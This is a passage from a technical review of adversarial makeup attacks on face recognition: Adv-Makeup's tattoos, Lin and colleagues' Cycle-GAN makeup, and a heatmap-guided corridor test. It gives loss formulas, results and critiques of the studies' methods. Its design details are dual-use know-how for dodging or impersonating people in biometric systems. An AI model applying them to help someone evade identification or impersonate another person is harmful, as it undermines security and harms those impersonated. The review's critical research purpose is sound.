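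$$T^i_{\text{te}}(\theta'_i)\approx T_{\text{te}}(\theta)-\alpha_1\,\nabla_\theta T_{\text{te}}(\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta T^i_{\text{tr}}(\theta),$$

where $T_{\text{te}}(\theta)$ is the loss on the held-back model before the trial step. The product at the end is positive when a change that helps against $F_i$ also helps against $F_L$. It is zero when the two have nothing to do with each other, and negative when progress on one model undoes progress on the other. Because training minimises the whole expression, it rewards solutions where the surrogates agree on which changes help.

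The researchers hope that makeup that fools their three surrogate models will also fool a system they have never seen. That is more plausible when the surrogates are numerous and varied, and three is a small number. If all three share a weakness, the procedure treats it as general, even if the attacked system doesn't have it. Other transfer-based attacks carry a similar risk, including the eye makeup attack in *Adv-Eye* (Pi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023).

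### Results on edited photographs

The researchers tested the generated makeup on two datasets. LFW (Labeled Faces in the Wild) contains 13,233 mostly low-quality web photographs of 5,749 people, and the researchers drew 1,000 random pairs of different people from it. LADN contains high-quality frontal portraits and supplied 100 bare faces and 10 target people for another 1,000 pairs.

The researchers compared Adv-Makeup with seven other methods. Four are general ways of computing pixel noise, which the researchers confined to the same eye mask. They include MI-FGSM, which changes the pixels in small steps and carries over some of the direction of earlier steps, and C&W, which looks for the smallest change that works. The other three, Adv-Hat, Adv-Glasses and Adv-Patch, are patterns made to be printed. The researchers attacked each of the four standard models in turn. The table gives success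 rates in percent from *Adv-Makeup*, at each model's threshold for a nominal FMR of 1%. "Best rival" is the most successful of the seven other methods in that test.

| Attacked model | LFW: Adv-Makeup | LFW: without meta-learning | LFW: best rival | LADN: Adv-Makeup | LADN: without meta-learning | LADN: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 7.59 | 5.23 | 4.75 (MI-FGSM) | 23.25 | 21.43 | 13.43 (MI-FGSM) |
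| IRSE50 | 17.16 | 15.91 | 16.21 (MI-FGSM) | 59.06 | 56.17 | 40.92 (MI-FGSM) |
| FaceNet | 5.98 | 5.06 | 4.65 (Adv-Patch) | 33.17 | 32.61 | 21.34 (C&W) |
| MobileFace | 22.03 | 19.55 | 20.36 (Adv-Hat) | 63.74 | 61.62 | 52.36 (MI-FGSM) |

Adv-Makeup came first in all eight tests, but its lead varied widely. On the LADN portraits it beat the best rival by 10 to 18 percentage points. On LFW it led by about 1 to 3 points, and at least 78% of attempts failed against each model. With 1,000 pairs, a success rate of 17% has a margin of error of more than 2 points either way, so the 0.95-point lead on IRSE50 is no evidence of a better method.

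Meta-learning accounts for little of the success. The columns without it use the same generator and blending with ordinary ensemble training, and their results are only 0.6 to 2.9 points below the full method's. On LFW, the full method needs that gain to beat the best rival on two of the models. On the LADN portraits, the version without meta-learning leads the best rival by 8 to 15 points, at least four-fifths of the full method's lead, so most of the advantage there must come from the generator and its training. One plausible reason is that eye shadow is made of broad, smooth areas of colour, which different models may process similarly, whereas pixel noise can exploit details that matter only to the surrogates.

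The gain from meta-learning is probably real, since it appears in all eight tests, but its size is uncertain. Most of the individual differences could be due to chance in samples of this size. The 1,000 LADN pairs also reuse the same 100 faces and 10 targets, so they carry less information than 1,000 unrelated pairs would. A rate of 7.59% would mean 75.9 successes in 1,000 attempts, so the figures are presumably averages over several runs. Reporting the spread between those runs would have shown how stable a gain of one or two points is.

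The choice of photographs had a much larger effect than the choice of training method. Adv-Makeup's success rate was roughly three to five times higher on the LADN portraits than on LFW. Part of the gap may arise because the generator works better on the kind of portrait it learned from. But MI-FGSM has no generator to train, and its rates also rose, from 16% to 41% on IRSE50 and from 14% to 52% on MobileFace, so something about the pictures or the pairs must have made impersonation easier for every method. Frontal portraits, for example, show both eyes clearly. The small number of targets could also matter. Each of the ten accounts for a tenth of the attempts, so one person whom the models readily confuse with others can raise the total by several points.

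The comparison doesn't include success rates for bare faces, which would help to separate these explanations. These thresholds wrongly match well over 1% of strangers when the photographs are uncropped, so part of a 6% or 7% success rate on LFW could come from people who would have matched their target without makeup. Such false matches are less likely to explain the much higher rates on the LADN portraits, especially as the weakest rival methods reached only about 2% to 9% on three of the four models.

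At an FMR of 1%, the skilled artists in the previous section passed for their targets in about 90% of comparisons on ArcFace, while Adv-Makeup's best figure, in edited images, was 64%. The artists could make up the whole face, and they published their successes. The generator could change only the skin around the eyes, and its targets were not chosen for their resemblance to the attacker. A rate of 64% is strong for such a small area of colour, but it applies to a lenient threshold. The artists succeeded far less often at stricter thresholds, and Adv-Makeup gives no figures at those thresholds for the four models.

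### Tattoos in front of the camera

For the physical test, the researchers turned the generated eye shadow into temporary tattoos and stuck them around the eyes of 20 wearers, balanced by sex and age. They picked 20 targets at random from the makeup collection. They then submitted the resulting pictures to two commercial services, Face++ from the Chinese company Megvii and Microsoft's online face verification. This was a black-box test because neither service reveals its model.

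Both services return a confidence score for each pair of faces, and the customer chooses the minimum score that counts as a match. The researchers plotted the average success rate against this threshold for the tattoos, Adv-Hat and Adv-Glasses. The tattoos were substantially more successful than the hat or the glasses on both services. The researchers published the curves without singling out a success rate at any one threshold.

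Face++ and Microsoft each report confidence on their own scale, so equal scores from the two services needn't be equally strong evidence of a match. Without the false match rate at each point of the curve, readers can't tell whether a given level of success would matter at a border gate or only on a website with a very permissive threshold. The sample is also small. If each of the 20 wearers imitated one target, a single success changes the rate by 5 percentage points, and 10 successes in 20 attempts would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

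The test cannot show how much of the effect survives on skin because it has no matching digital condition. The researchers tested the four standard models on edited photographs, but tested the commercial services on people wearing the tattoos. To measure the loss, they could have edited the same designs into photographs of the same 20 people, sent those to Face++ and Microsoft, and compared the results. The earlier experiments with computer-generated stickers did make this comparison, and impersonation succeeded about half as often when volunteers wore the stickers as it did digitally. The loss for the tattoos may have been larger or smaller.

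Two further controls would have been useful. Pictures of the 20 wearers without makeup would show how often they already matched their targets. Tattoos of ordinary eye shadow, whose design was not computed, would show how much of the effect comes from having any colour around the eyes. The hat and the glasses only partly fill this gap, since they are rival attacks that cover other parts of the head. Their results do make it unlikely that just any computed pattern would have worked as well as the eye shadow.

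The researchers also photographed wearers with their heads turned and judged the tattoos the most stable of the three attacks under large changes of pose. Their evidence is a set of example pictures with confidence scores, including some where the wearer and target are of different sexes. The training losses don't simulate turned heads, different lighting or the colours a printer can produce, so any stability is a by-product of the smooth design. An and colleagues, whose own method did better in their tests, note that Adv-Makeup attacks each picture separately, without keeping the makeup consistent between poses, and that the altered eye area visibly differs from the surrounding skin.

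### Why print makeup at all?

Adv-Makeup's eye shadow was printed as a temporary tattoo, so the printer set its shape and colour and the person applying it only had to position it correctly. Someone painting the same design with a brush would also have to match each shade, reproduce the outline, control the thickness of the pigment and do the same on the other eye. The tattoo avoids these sources of error, so Adv-Makeup's physical results probably overstate what the same design would achieve as actual cosmetics.

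Printing the eye shadow makes an experiment easier to repeat, because every wearer of a design gets the same pattern. Researchers can then test whether the design transfers to an unknown system without the result also depending on someone's skill at applying makeup.

A tattoo is more like the stickers in earlier attacks than eye shadow from a palette. It can hold gradual changes of colour and small details that a makeup artist might be unable to copy, and a recognition model may depend on those details. A design that works as a tattoo could therefore fail when painted, even if the artist places it perfectly. An attack meant for real cosmetics has to allow for these differences during the digital design stage, either by restricting the design to shapes and colours that people can paint or by training it to work despite their mistakes.

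## Full-face makeup trained to tolerate errors of application

In 2021, the same year as Adv-Makeup, Lin, Hsu and colleagues at two Taiwanese universities and IBM tested adversarial makeup applied by hand with real cosmetics instead of printed. *Real-World Adversarial Examples Involving Makeup Application* describes their method, which computes makeup for the whole face. They expected mistakes in the application, so they included a simple simulation of those mistakes in the computation. A conference version, *Real-World Adversarial Examples Via Makeup*, followed in 2022.

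The white-box attack targeted a classifier, a network that assigns every picture to one person on a fixed list, in this case eight colleagues from the researchers' laboratory. The network had the VGG16 design, which Adv-Makeup used to compare textures.

### Learning makeup from unpaired pictures

Lin and colleagues trained their makeup generator with Cycle-GAN, a method for unpaired pictures that Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*. Training would have been easiest with pairs of pictures showing the same face in the same pose, with and without makeup, but Lin's team had no such pairs. They had 2,286 training pictures of their colleagues' bare faces and 361 from Chen and colleagues' dataset of celebrity imitations.

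A Cycle-GAN has two generators. Here, $G$ adds makeup to a bare face $x$, and $R$ removes makeup from a made-up face $y$. One discriminator compares the output of $G$ with real made-up faces, and another compares the output of $R$ with real bare faces.

The discriminators only check whether a picture looks like a real made-up or bare face. $G$ could satisfy its discriminator by returning the same convincing made-up woman for every input, which would be useless as a design for anyone else. Zhu, Park and colleagues prevented this with a cycle-consistency loss. They compare it to translating a sentence from English into French and back, which should give the original sentence:

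$$L_{\text{cycle}}=\mathbb{E}\,\|R(G(x))-x\|_1+\mathbb{E}\,\|G(R(y))-y\|_1$$

The symbol $\|\cdot\|_1$ stands for the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. If $G$ swapped the wearer's face for someone else's, $R$ would have nothing from which to restore the original, and the loss would be large. An identity loss adds that $R$ should leave a bare face alone and $G$ should leave a made-up one alone:

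$$L_{\text{identity}}=\mathbb{E}\,\|R(x)-x\|_1+\mathbb{E}\,\|G(y)-y\|_1$$

With $L_{\text{GAN}}$ for the usual contest between generators and discriminators, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ for the attack on the classifier, the total is

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{GAN}}+100\,L_{\text{cycle}}+50\,L_{\text{identity}}+L_{\text{adv}}.$$

None of these terms limits the changes to what cosmetics can do. Adv-Makeup could alter only the skin inside a mask around the eyes, whereas this generator redraws the whole cropped picture. Lin and colleagues mention that a prominent feature of the target person, such as eyeglasses, may appear in the generated picture. Someone reproducing that picture in makeup would have to omit the glasses or paint them on, and either way would lose whatever they contributed to the attack.

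### The attack loss and its safety margin

The classifier's last layer produces a score $z_i$ for each of the eight people, and the person with the highest score is its answer. For dodging, with $w$ as the wearer, the attack loss is

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\max\Big\{z_w-\max_{i\neq w}z_i,\;-\kappa\Big\}.$$

Suppose the wearer's bare face scores 9 for himself and 4 for the most similar colleague, so the loss is 5. If makeup changes these scores to 6 and 7, the loss falls to −1 and the classifier identifies him as the colleague. The impersonation loss falls as the target person's score rises above everyone else's.

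The number $\kappa$ sets how far training should push the wrong person's score above the wearer's. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review that covers this type of loss, points out that with $\kappa=0$ a further slight change to the picture may undo the attack. Lin and colleagues chose $\kappa=5$, so training rewards the generator for increasing the wrong person's lead until it reaches 5 points. When the classifier converts its scores into probabilities, this lead makes the wrong person about $e^5\approx148$ times as probable as the wearer.

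This margin also gives some protection against careless application. A wrong shade or a crooked line may lower the attack's score by a point or two without changing the outcome. But real errors may exceed the margin, because the generator is not trained on them.

### What blur can stand in for

Lin and colleagues explicitly allow for human error by applying Gaussian blur to the generated picture before the classifier scores it. The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, giving nearby pixels the most weight. A person can't reproduce the edges of a computed design exactly, so the attack has to work when those edges are soft. The discriminators still receive the unblurred picture.

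Blur discourages designs that depend on fine detail. If the blur has a standard deviation of 3 pixels, a long line 2 pixels wide keeps only about 26% of its contrast at the centre. A generator trained through such blur gains little from thin lines and more from broad areas of colour, which are also easier to paint. Lin and colleagues do not report how strong their blur was. Wang and colleagues describe it as softening the edges of the makeup, and list the same technique for the eye makeup in Adv-Eye. However, Lin and colleagues' formula blurs the whole generated face, including the wearer's own eyes and mouth. Some of the success in training may therefore come from blurring the wearer's features, an effect that would be absent from a sharp camera picture.

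They write that their attack overcomes errors of colour and position, but blur is a poor model of either. A large patch of blush that is too red stays too red after blurring. An and colleagues, who tested their own makeup attack, wrote that the cosmetics and the camera made slight colour differences between the digital design and the photographed result unavoidable. Blur also treats both sides of the face alike, so it can't represent one eyebrow drawn higher than the other or a lamp that leaves half the face in shadow.

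Its relation to misplaced makeup is less obvious. If someone painted the same design many times, each time shifted by a small random distance, the average of the pictures would be a blurred copy of the design. But the camera photographs only one attempt. An eyeliner stroke 3 pixels too high is still dark and sharp, whereas the blurred version is a pale, wide stroke in the right place. The classifier's output may be quite different for the two.

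Expectation over transformation, the averaging over simulated conditions that some physical attacks use, models this kind of error more directly. With $t$ as a random change to the design, the program minimises the average loss over separately scored pictures:

$$\min_G\;\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L_{\text{adv}}\big(t(G(x))\big)\big]$$

Blurring averages the pictures before computing a single loss. In *AdvHat*, Komkov and Petiushko (2019) used the fuller approach for a printed sticker on a hat. They slightly varied the sticker's curvature, tilt and position, and the cropping of the face, then averaged the results. When ten people wore the stickers, most of their similarity scores against their own photographs fell by more than 0.5. For makeup, the random changes could include a different shade, a shifted outline or an error on only one side of the face.

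The experiment doesn't show whether blur helped, because Lin and colleagues report no comparison with a design trained without blur and applied by the same person to the same face. Any success could equally come from the margin, the large painted area or the weakness of the classifier.

### Eight colleagues and one phone

The researchers trained two versions of the classifier, one starting from weights already trained on faces and the other from scratch. The first correctly identified 98.41% of 254 test pictures of the eight colleagues and the second 97.64%, a difference of about two pictures. A detector cropped the faces, but the researchers omitted the alignment step that is normal in deployed systems.

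After training the generator, the researchers chose the designs that looked most natural. Someone then applied the makeup to the attacker, who was one of the eight, and the researchers filmed him with the rear camera of an Asus phone. They measured the percentage of video frames that the classifier assigned to each person. They do not say who applied the makeup, but Wang and colleagues write that makeup artists did. Who applied it matters because the method is meant to tolerate human error, and a professional probably makes fewer and smaller errors than a wearer with a mirror.

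In the dodging test, the classifier with the pre-trained weights assigned no frames to the wearer. It identified him as one particular colleague in 34% of frames, so the other 66% must have been assigned to the remaining six people. The applied makeup visibly differed from the digital design, and Lin and colleagues take the result as evidence that the attack can tolerate such differences.

The makeup clearly worked for this wearer in this video. But neighbouring frames show nearly the same face in nearly the same light, so hundreds of frames are much weaker evidence than hundreds of separate attempts. Reapplying the same design on another day would have been a better test of whether it tolerates errors of application.

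The researchers computed designs to impersonate each of the other seven colleagues, against both classifiers. They mark some of the physical attempts as failures and give no overall success rate. The classifier trained from scratch assigned a larger share of the frames to some targets than the other classifier did.

Two other percentages in the paper, 84% and 96%, are easy to mistake for success rates. The text presents them as the accuracy of the physical attack on the pre-trained classifier and on the one trained from scratch, which would mean that the attack usually works. But the caption of Figure 6, to which the text refers, describes them as the rates at which the classifiers identify the attacker as himself.

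The caption fits the rest of the paper better. The text attributes the 96% to the greater robustness of the classifier trained from scratch, which identifies the attacker correctly even when the viewing angle changes. For the dodging test, the text gives the 84% and then describes the attacker's accuracy as falling to 0%. A dodging attack succeeds in every frame that isn't assigned to the wearer, so an accuracy of 0% means a success rate of 100%, not 84%. The two figures are probably baselines without makeup, and "attack" may be a slip for "attacker".

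The caption doesn't state whether he was wearing makeup, so this is an inference. If it is right, makeup reduced recognition from 84% of frames to none, and the pre-trained classifier already misidentified his bare face in 16% of frames. The 0% result holds either way. Neither 84% nor 96% is safe to quote as the success rate of handmade adversarial makeup.

The study also lacks a control with ordinary makeup, such as the random makeup Guetta et al. used in their live test. The classifier had learned to recognize the eight colleagues from bare-faced pictures, so any heavy makeup might have confused it.

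### Why a wrong name among eight is weak evidence

*FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes closed-set systems, which are tested only on people who appeared in their training data, from open-set systems, which are usually tested on people who did not. Lin and colleagues attacked a closed-set classifier, whereas verification is normally an open-set task.

The closed-set classifier has no "none of these" output. Suppose it gives a made-up face a probability of 20% for one colleague, 19% for the wearer and about 10% for each of the other six. It outputs the first colleague's name, so the makeup has apparently achieved both dodging and impersonation. In a verification system, the same face might still match the wearer's own photograph and fall far short of matching the colleague's.

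A complete stranger with no makeup would also be identified as one of the eight. Günther, Cruz and Rudd (2017) point out in *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* that real systems can't assume everyone in front of the camera is enrolled, and must be able to reject unknown people. Komkov and Petiushko likewise require the best match to pass a threshold. They published similarity scores instead of a success rate for their hat stickers because the rate would depend on a threshold that varies with the system's purpose.

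The small number of people is a separate weakness. A network can tell eight colleagues apart by their hairstyles or glasses, which would help little among thousands of people. An and colleagues found that printed adversarial glasses, which had worked on models covering at most 143 people, failed in their physical example against a model covering about 2,600. The models also differed in other ways, so the number of people may not fully explain the failure. Their makeup study includes a commercial classifier covering only eight people, though the attackers were not among the eight.

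Tong and colleagues tested five face recognition systems with pixel changes, glasses, stickers and face masks, all in edited images, and found the open-set systems more vulnerable than the closed-set ones. Lin and colleagues' makeup might therefore have worked against a verification system too. They could have checked by using a standard model such as FaceNet to compare the same video frames with photographs of the wearer and his colleagues. This would also have tested whether the attack transferred to another model, which the study did not examine.

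## The corridor test of natural makeup at Ben-Gurion University

Guetta and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel tested hand-applied makeup on an open-set system in the same year that Lin and colleagues attacked a closed-set classifier. They enrolled 20 volunteers on a watchlist. A makeup artist applied the makeup, and the volunteers walked down a corridor past two cameras.

The researchers aimed to dodge a black-box face recognition system with makeup ordinary enough to wear in places such as airports. The system used an ArcFace model, and they designed the makeup using FaceNet as a surrogate.

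### Finding where makeup matters

The design begins with a heatmap of the wearer's photograph, which marks the areas where a change would most affect FaceNet's output. Guetta and colleagues computed the heatmap from the gradient of a modified triplet loss. The original triplet loss, which was used to train FaceNet, compares three pictures: an anchor $x_a$, a second picture $x_p$ of the same person, and a picture $x_n$ of someone else.

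$$L_{\text{triplet}}=\max\big\{\|f(x_a)-f(x_p)\|^2-\|f(x_a)-f(x_n)\|^2+\alpha,\;0\big\}$$

Training lowers this loss until the anchor is closer to the same person's picture than to the other person's by at least the margin $\alpha$, which is 0.2 in FaceNet.

An attacker can't simply reuse the training formula. Suppose the wearer's photograph has a squared distance of 0.4 to another picture of the wearer and 1.9 to a stranger's. The first expression in the braces is 0.4 − 1.9 + 0.2 = −1.3, so the loss is 0, and it stays at 0 when any pixel changes slightly. The gradient is then zero everywhere and the heatmap is blank. The simplest modification is to remove the lower limit. With $x$ for the wearer's current picture, and without the constant margin, this leaves

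$$D(x)=\|f(x)-f(x_p)\|^2-\|f(x)-f(x_n)\|^2=2\cos\big(f(x),f(x_n)\big)-2\cos\big(f(x),f(x_p)\big).$$

The second form follows because the embeddings have length one. Raising $D$ makes the wearer less similar to their own photograph and more similar to someone else's. The gradient of $D$ has a value for every pixel, and a little makeup should have the most effect where those values are large.

A gradient is only accurate for small changes, though, and a layer of makeup changes the image too much, so an operator designs the makeup in steps. The operator first adds everyday makeup to the most important region of the photograph. If FaceNet still recognises the face, the operator adds more makeup where the heatmap indicates next, and repeats this until FaceNet no longer recognises it.

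The operator applied the digital makeup with YouCam Makeup, a selfie app, according to Motherboard's *Researchers Defeated Advanced Facial Recognition Tech Using Makeup*. A person therefore placed the makeup, whereas a generator drew it in Adv-Makeup and in Lin and colleagues' study. The heatmap shows the operator which region to make up, but the operator chooses the product and shade. This keeps the design close to what real cosmetics can do. It also means that no step searches for the colour that would mislead FaceNet most, and that two operators with the same heatmap could produce quite different faces.

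Later work on heatmaps gives limited support to aiming makeup at particular areas. Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi (2025), in *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks*, studied nine recognition models and 1,000 people with a different heatmap method. They covered the 1% of pixels that mattered most and tested whether this also worked on other models. It lowered cosine similarity by 0.115 on average, about four times the 0.029 drop from covering the same number of random pixels. Still, a drop of 0.115 would rarely be enough to hide someone whose pictures normally score 0.6. The models also gave some weight to almost the whole face, which may be why a design needs makeup in several places.

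The important areas differ from person to person, so a design made for one face may have little effect on another. They also vary between pictures of the same person. For one individual, Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that the nose contained from 4% to 44% of the most important pixels, depending on the picture. A heatmap from a single photograph could therefore be a poor guide to which areas the model will use when the wearer turns their head in a corridor.

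### From the app to the skin

Guetta told Motherboard that the makeup artist just looked at the makeup in the edited image and tried to copy it, and that the copy was imperfect but still worked. The artist used conventional techniques and neutral colours.

Unlike Lin and colleagues' method, the loop does not account for errors in applying the makeup. If the designs tolerate such errors, this is probably because they consist of ordinary makeup. An operator who adds blush or contouring from an app has little opportunity to include details that a brush cannot reproduce.

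Motherboard also reports that the researchers think anyone could use the method with makeup from a shop. The experiment doesn't test this, because a makeup artist did the copying. But Guetta told Communications of the ACM that adversarial makeup may not become common because a natural look is hard to achieve. She added that it is easier to produce for men.

### Twenty people, three walks each

The researchers tested the edited photographs before anyone put on real makeup. ArcFace recognised none of the 20 faces with adversarial makeup, but all 20 with random makeup, meaning everyday makeup not guided by the heatmap. FaceNet also failed on the adversarial pictures, but that was guaranteed because the loop stops only when FaceNet fails. The ArcFace result tests whether the attack transfers to another model, and 20 out of 20 is a strong result for a design computed on a single surrogate, though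 it covers only one pair of models.

In the corridor, each participant walked past the cameras once without makeup, once with random makeup and once with adversarial makeup. A detector called MTCNN found the faces in the video, and ArcFace compared them with the enrolled people. The main measure was the share of frames in which the system recognised the participant. Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Mask*, a study from the same laboratory, define this recognition rate as

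$$\text{RR}=\frac{\text{frames in which the system recognises the person}}{\text{frames in which it detects and analyses a face}}.$$

Single frames produce false alarms, so Guetta and colleagues had their surveillance system raise an alarm only after it had recognised a person in seven frames. The table gives the recognition rates in percent.

| Condition | Average of 20 people | Least recognised person | Most recognised person |
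|---|---|---|---|
| No makeup | 47.57 | 20.69 | 73.68 |
| Random makeup | 33.73 | 4.39 | 65.0 |
| Adversarial makeup | 1.22 | 0 | 5.22 |

With adversarial makeup, the system never recognised 12 of the 20 participants, and it recognised the other eight in about 3% of frames on average. The highest rate with the makeup, 5.22%, was a quarter of the lowest rate without makeup. Recognition fell for every participant, so chance is not a plausible explanation, but 20 people are too few to estimate the rates precisely.

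Motherboard reported a success rate as high as 98%. This is the share of frames in which the system failed to recognise the wearer, not the share of people who got past it, and it seems to be derived from the 1.22% recognition rate. By the same measure, the success rate without makeup was 52%.

Both the match rate and the number of frames determine whether the alarm goes off. At the average rate of 1.22%, a wearer would have to appear in about 570 frames to collect seven matches. At 5.22%, 134 frames would be enough. Someone who walks slowly or passes several cameras in an airport gives the system many more chances than someone walking down one corridor. Requiring the matches to occur close together would reduce this risk for the wearer. Zolfi and colleagues used such a rule in their own corridor test, which required seven matches in any ten frames.

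### Participant 9 and the random makeup

Random makeup, the control that Lin and colleagues' study lacked, reduced the recognition rate in the corridor by almost 14 percentage points, a relative drop of 29%. Guetta told Communications of the ACM that normal makeup did not fool the models, which is true of the edited photographs but too strong for the corridor test.

For participant 9, random makeup alone seems to have prevented the alarm. The system recognised this person in 4.39% of frames, a lower rate than for the most recognised person in adversarial makeup, and the detailed results list no alarm. An alarm requires seven matches. If the rate is a simple count over the whole walk, the only way to get 4.39% with fewer than seven matches is five frames out of 114.

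At the other extreme, the system recognised participants 10, 12 and 16 more often in random makeup than with bare faces. The makeup may have emphasised features that the model uses. A simpler explanation is that two walks by the same person can differ a good deal, because people look down, change pace or turn their heads. With one walk per condition, the experiment can't separate these differences from the effect of makeup. A second bare-faced walk by each participant would have shown how much the recognition rate varies without makeup. This variation makes the individual results for random makeup hard to interpret, including participant 9's, but it can hardly explain why the rate fell to about 5% or less for all 20 people in adversarial makeup.

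Random and adversarial makeup differ by 32.5 percentage points, but the heatmap's guidance on placement may not explain the whole gap. The loop keeps adding makeup until FaceNet fails, whereas random makeup doesn't have to make it fail. If the adversarial designs covered more skin or used stronger contrasts, some of the gap comes from the amount or contrast of the makeup. A closer control would put the same amount of the same products on areas of the face with low heatmap values.

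The loop also selects designs, since every adversarial design had already fooled FaceNet before the artist copied it. If an operator ignored the heatmap, added makeup wherever they liked and stopped when FaceNet failed, the resulting designs might also do well against ArcFace. In that case, the trial and error would explain more of the success than the heatmap. The corridor results show that makeup designed with the help of a model works much better than makeup designed without one, but they don't show which part of the procedure is responsible.

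### A system that missed half the bare frames

Even without makeup, the system recognised participants in fewer than half of the frames. That low baseline makes it hard to predict how well the makeup would work against a better system, though it doesn't invalidate the comparison between conditions.

Zolfi and colleagues' test gives an idea of how much such baselines vary. They also sent volunteers down a corridor and attacked an ArcFace model, but with computed patterns printed on face masks. Their system recognised bare faces in 74.83% of frames. When the 30 participants wore an ordinary blue disposable mask, it still recognised them in 53.04%, a higher rate than the makeup study's system achieved on bare faces. Zolfi and colleagues had helped their system recognise masked faces by adding pictures with digital masks to the enrolled photographs. In relative terms, the disposable mask and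 the random makeup each cut recognition by about 29%. It would be surprising if everyday makeup disguised a face as well as a mask over the nose and mouth, since Drozdowski and colleagues found that it had almost no effect on clear photographs at ordinary thresholds.

The likely reason is that many bare-faced frames in the makeup study scored close to the threshold, where a slight drop turns a match into a miss. A rough estimate of the effect assumes that the similarity scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in all three conditions. The bare-faced recognition rate of 47.57% then puts the average score 0.06 standard deviations below the threshold, compared with 0.42 for random makeup and 2.25 for adversarial makeup. By this estimate, random makeup lowered the scores by 0.36 standard deviations and adversarial makeup by 2.19, about six times as much.

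The same reductions look different on a system that starts from a higher rate:

| Frames recognised without makeup | With random makeup | With adversarial makeup |
|---|---|---|
| 47.57% (the makeup study) | 34% | 1% |
| 74.83% (the mask study) | 62% | 6% |
| 95% (a hypothetical better system) | 90% | 29% |

On the hypothetical system, a wearer who appeared in 115 frames would produce about 34 matches, nearly five times the number needed to trigger the alarm. The adversarial makeup would still greatly affect the scores, but most wearers would no longer escape detection.

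This calculation may underestimate the makeup's effect, because a better camera would also make the scores less erratic, so the same loss of similarity would amount to more standard deviations. The results from the edited photographs suggest the same. ArcFace recognised all 20 faces with random makeup, so the pictures were good enough, but it recognised none of the 20 with adversarial makeup. However, those designs were exact digital images, not an artist's copies. Clear, frontal photographs of the participants in their real makeup would show whether hand-applied makeup can still prevent recognition when the system otherwise works well.

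Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2025) also found poor recognition in a corridor. In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, they tested wearable disguises with open-source software and live cameras at a corridor door, in a hall and at a control gate. The software performed poorly in the hall too, and they ran their larger experiment at the gate. They also cite a British police trial from 2022 in which a live system correctly identified 89% of a group of test subjects on a sunny day in London. That is probably a rate per person, not per frame, but it suggests that professional systems can do considerably better than a research system in a corridor.

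### Two values for one threshold

The threshold may have contributed to the low baseline, and Guetta and colleagues report it inconsistently, as both 0.368 and 0.42. If both are cosine similarities for the ArcFace model, a frame that scores 0.40 is recognised under the first and missed under the second. Many bare-faced frames appear to score close to the threshold, so the choice could noticeably change the 47.57%. It matters less for the order of the three conditions, provided the same value applied to all of them.

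Both values also look high. For the ArcFace model in *HYDRO*, a threshold of 0.38 allowed one false match in 100,000 comparisons. Thresholds don't carry over exactly between versions of a model, and Zolfi and colleagues got 0.38 for a much looser FMR of 1%. However, they calculated it on faces with digital masks, which probably made different people look more alike and raised the threshold. If the makeup study's threshold was as strict as *HYDRO*'s figures suggest, it favoured the wearers. With the distribution of similarity scores in each condition, readers could check this by applying any threshold they liked.

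### Replies and later tests

Two computer scientists who commented for Communications of the ACM doubted the practical value of makeup against surveillance. Erik Learned-Miller of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, who helped create the LFW collection of faces, argued that credit cards and phones can also be used to track a person. A system could also use hair colour to tell the wearer from a few other people. These objections limit what makeup can achieve for privacy, but they don't affect the claim that the makeup defeats face recognition.

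Learned-Miller also objected that makeup draws attention, as did John Magee of Clark University. Both had bold designs in mind, and Learned-Miller spoke of looking like a mime artist. Guetta and colleagues chose everyday makeup to avoid this problem. Recognition rates can't show whether they succeeded, so human observers would have to judge. A design in neutral colours can still look odd if the loop puts makeup where people don't usually wear it, particularly on a man.

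Magee's stronger argument is that once someone publishes a way to fool a system, its developers can add examples to the training data. This would be straightforward for a fixed pattern that everyone wears. For makeup designed separately for each face, the developers would need many different examples, which they could produce by running the loop themselves. Guetta said that the method could help make recognition models more robust, and that the team planned to release its code to other researchers.

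Petrelli and colleagues later ran the most similar experiments, though these were not replications. Before building their wearable disguises, they painted their own faces with designs based on designers' intuition, not a model, and tested them on two recognition models, including FaceNet. Most of the makeup failed, and the design that worked was a geometric pattern that didn't look like everyday makeup. They suspect that makeup usually emphasises facial features instead of hiding them. The result agrees with the random-makeup control in Guetta and colleagues' edited photographs, and Petrelli and colleagues conclude that the computed pattern matters more than whether it is on a mask, a pair of glasses or the skin. They didn't test a computed makeup design, so their failures are not evidence against the heatmap method.

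*Adversarial Camouflage* cites the corridor study as a model for its own test, which also had 20 participants and compared a random design with computed ones. Its own conditions made recognition much easier. The participants posed for high-quality photographs in consistent light, and the ten models averaged 99.5% accuracy on bare faces. With the computed patterns, the larger ResNet and transformer models mostly stayed above 90%. This weaker effect would be expected if the corridor result came partly from a system that was already close to failing. But the patterns were stripes and chevrons designed to work on every face, while Guetta and colleagues fitted each design to one person, and that difference may also have weakened the effect.

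## ImU: one makeup style that works across head poses

A makeup design computed from a single photograph suits the pose in that photograph, but an access system may photograph the wearer from several angles. In 2023, An and colleagues at Purdue, Nanjing and Rutgers universities and the AI company Clarifai published ImU, an impersonation method that computes one makeup style for a set of photographs of the wearer. Cosmetology students applied several of the designs with real makeup.

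The researchers set four requirements for a physical attack. It must work on real photographs of an outsider, someone the system has not learned to recognise. A person must be able to reproduce the changes on skin, which rules out single red pixels. The result must not look suspicious to people nearby. The same change must also work from different angles, because an attacker can't hold an exact pose for the camera. The researchers judge that Adv-Makeup's eye shadow fully meets the first two requirements but only partly meets the last two.

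The last requirement is very hard to meet with pixel noise. *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks* tested faint noise on a classifier covering 2,622 people. Noise computed for one photograph of the attacker succeeded in 39.9% of cases. When the same noise had to work on two photographs of the attacker, the rate fell to 2.28%, and with three it fell to 0.6%. A pixel that lies on the cheek in one picture may lie on the nose in the next, so a fixed pattern of pixels can't move with the face as it turns. An and colleagues therefore used the image generator StyleGAN to find a change to the face itself instead of to the pixels of a particular picture.

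### StyleGAN's latent space

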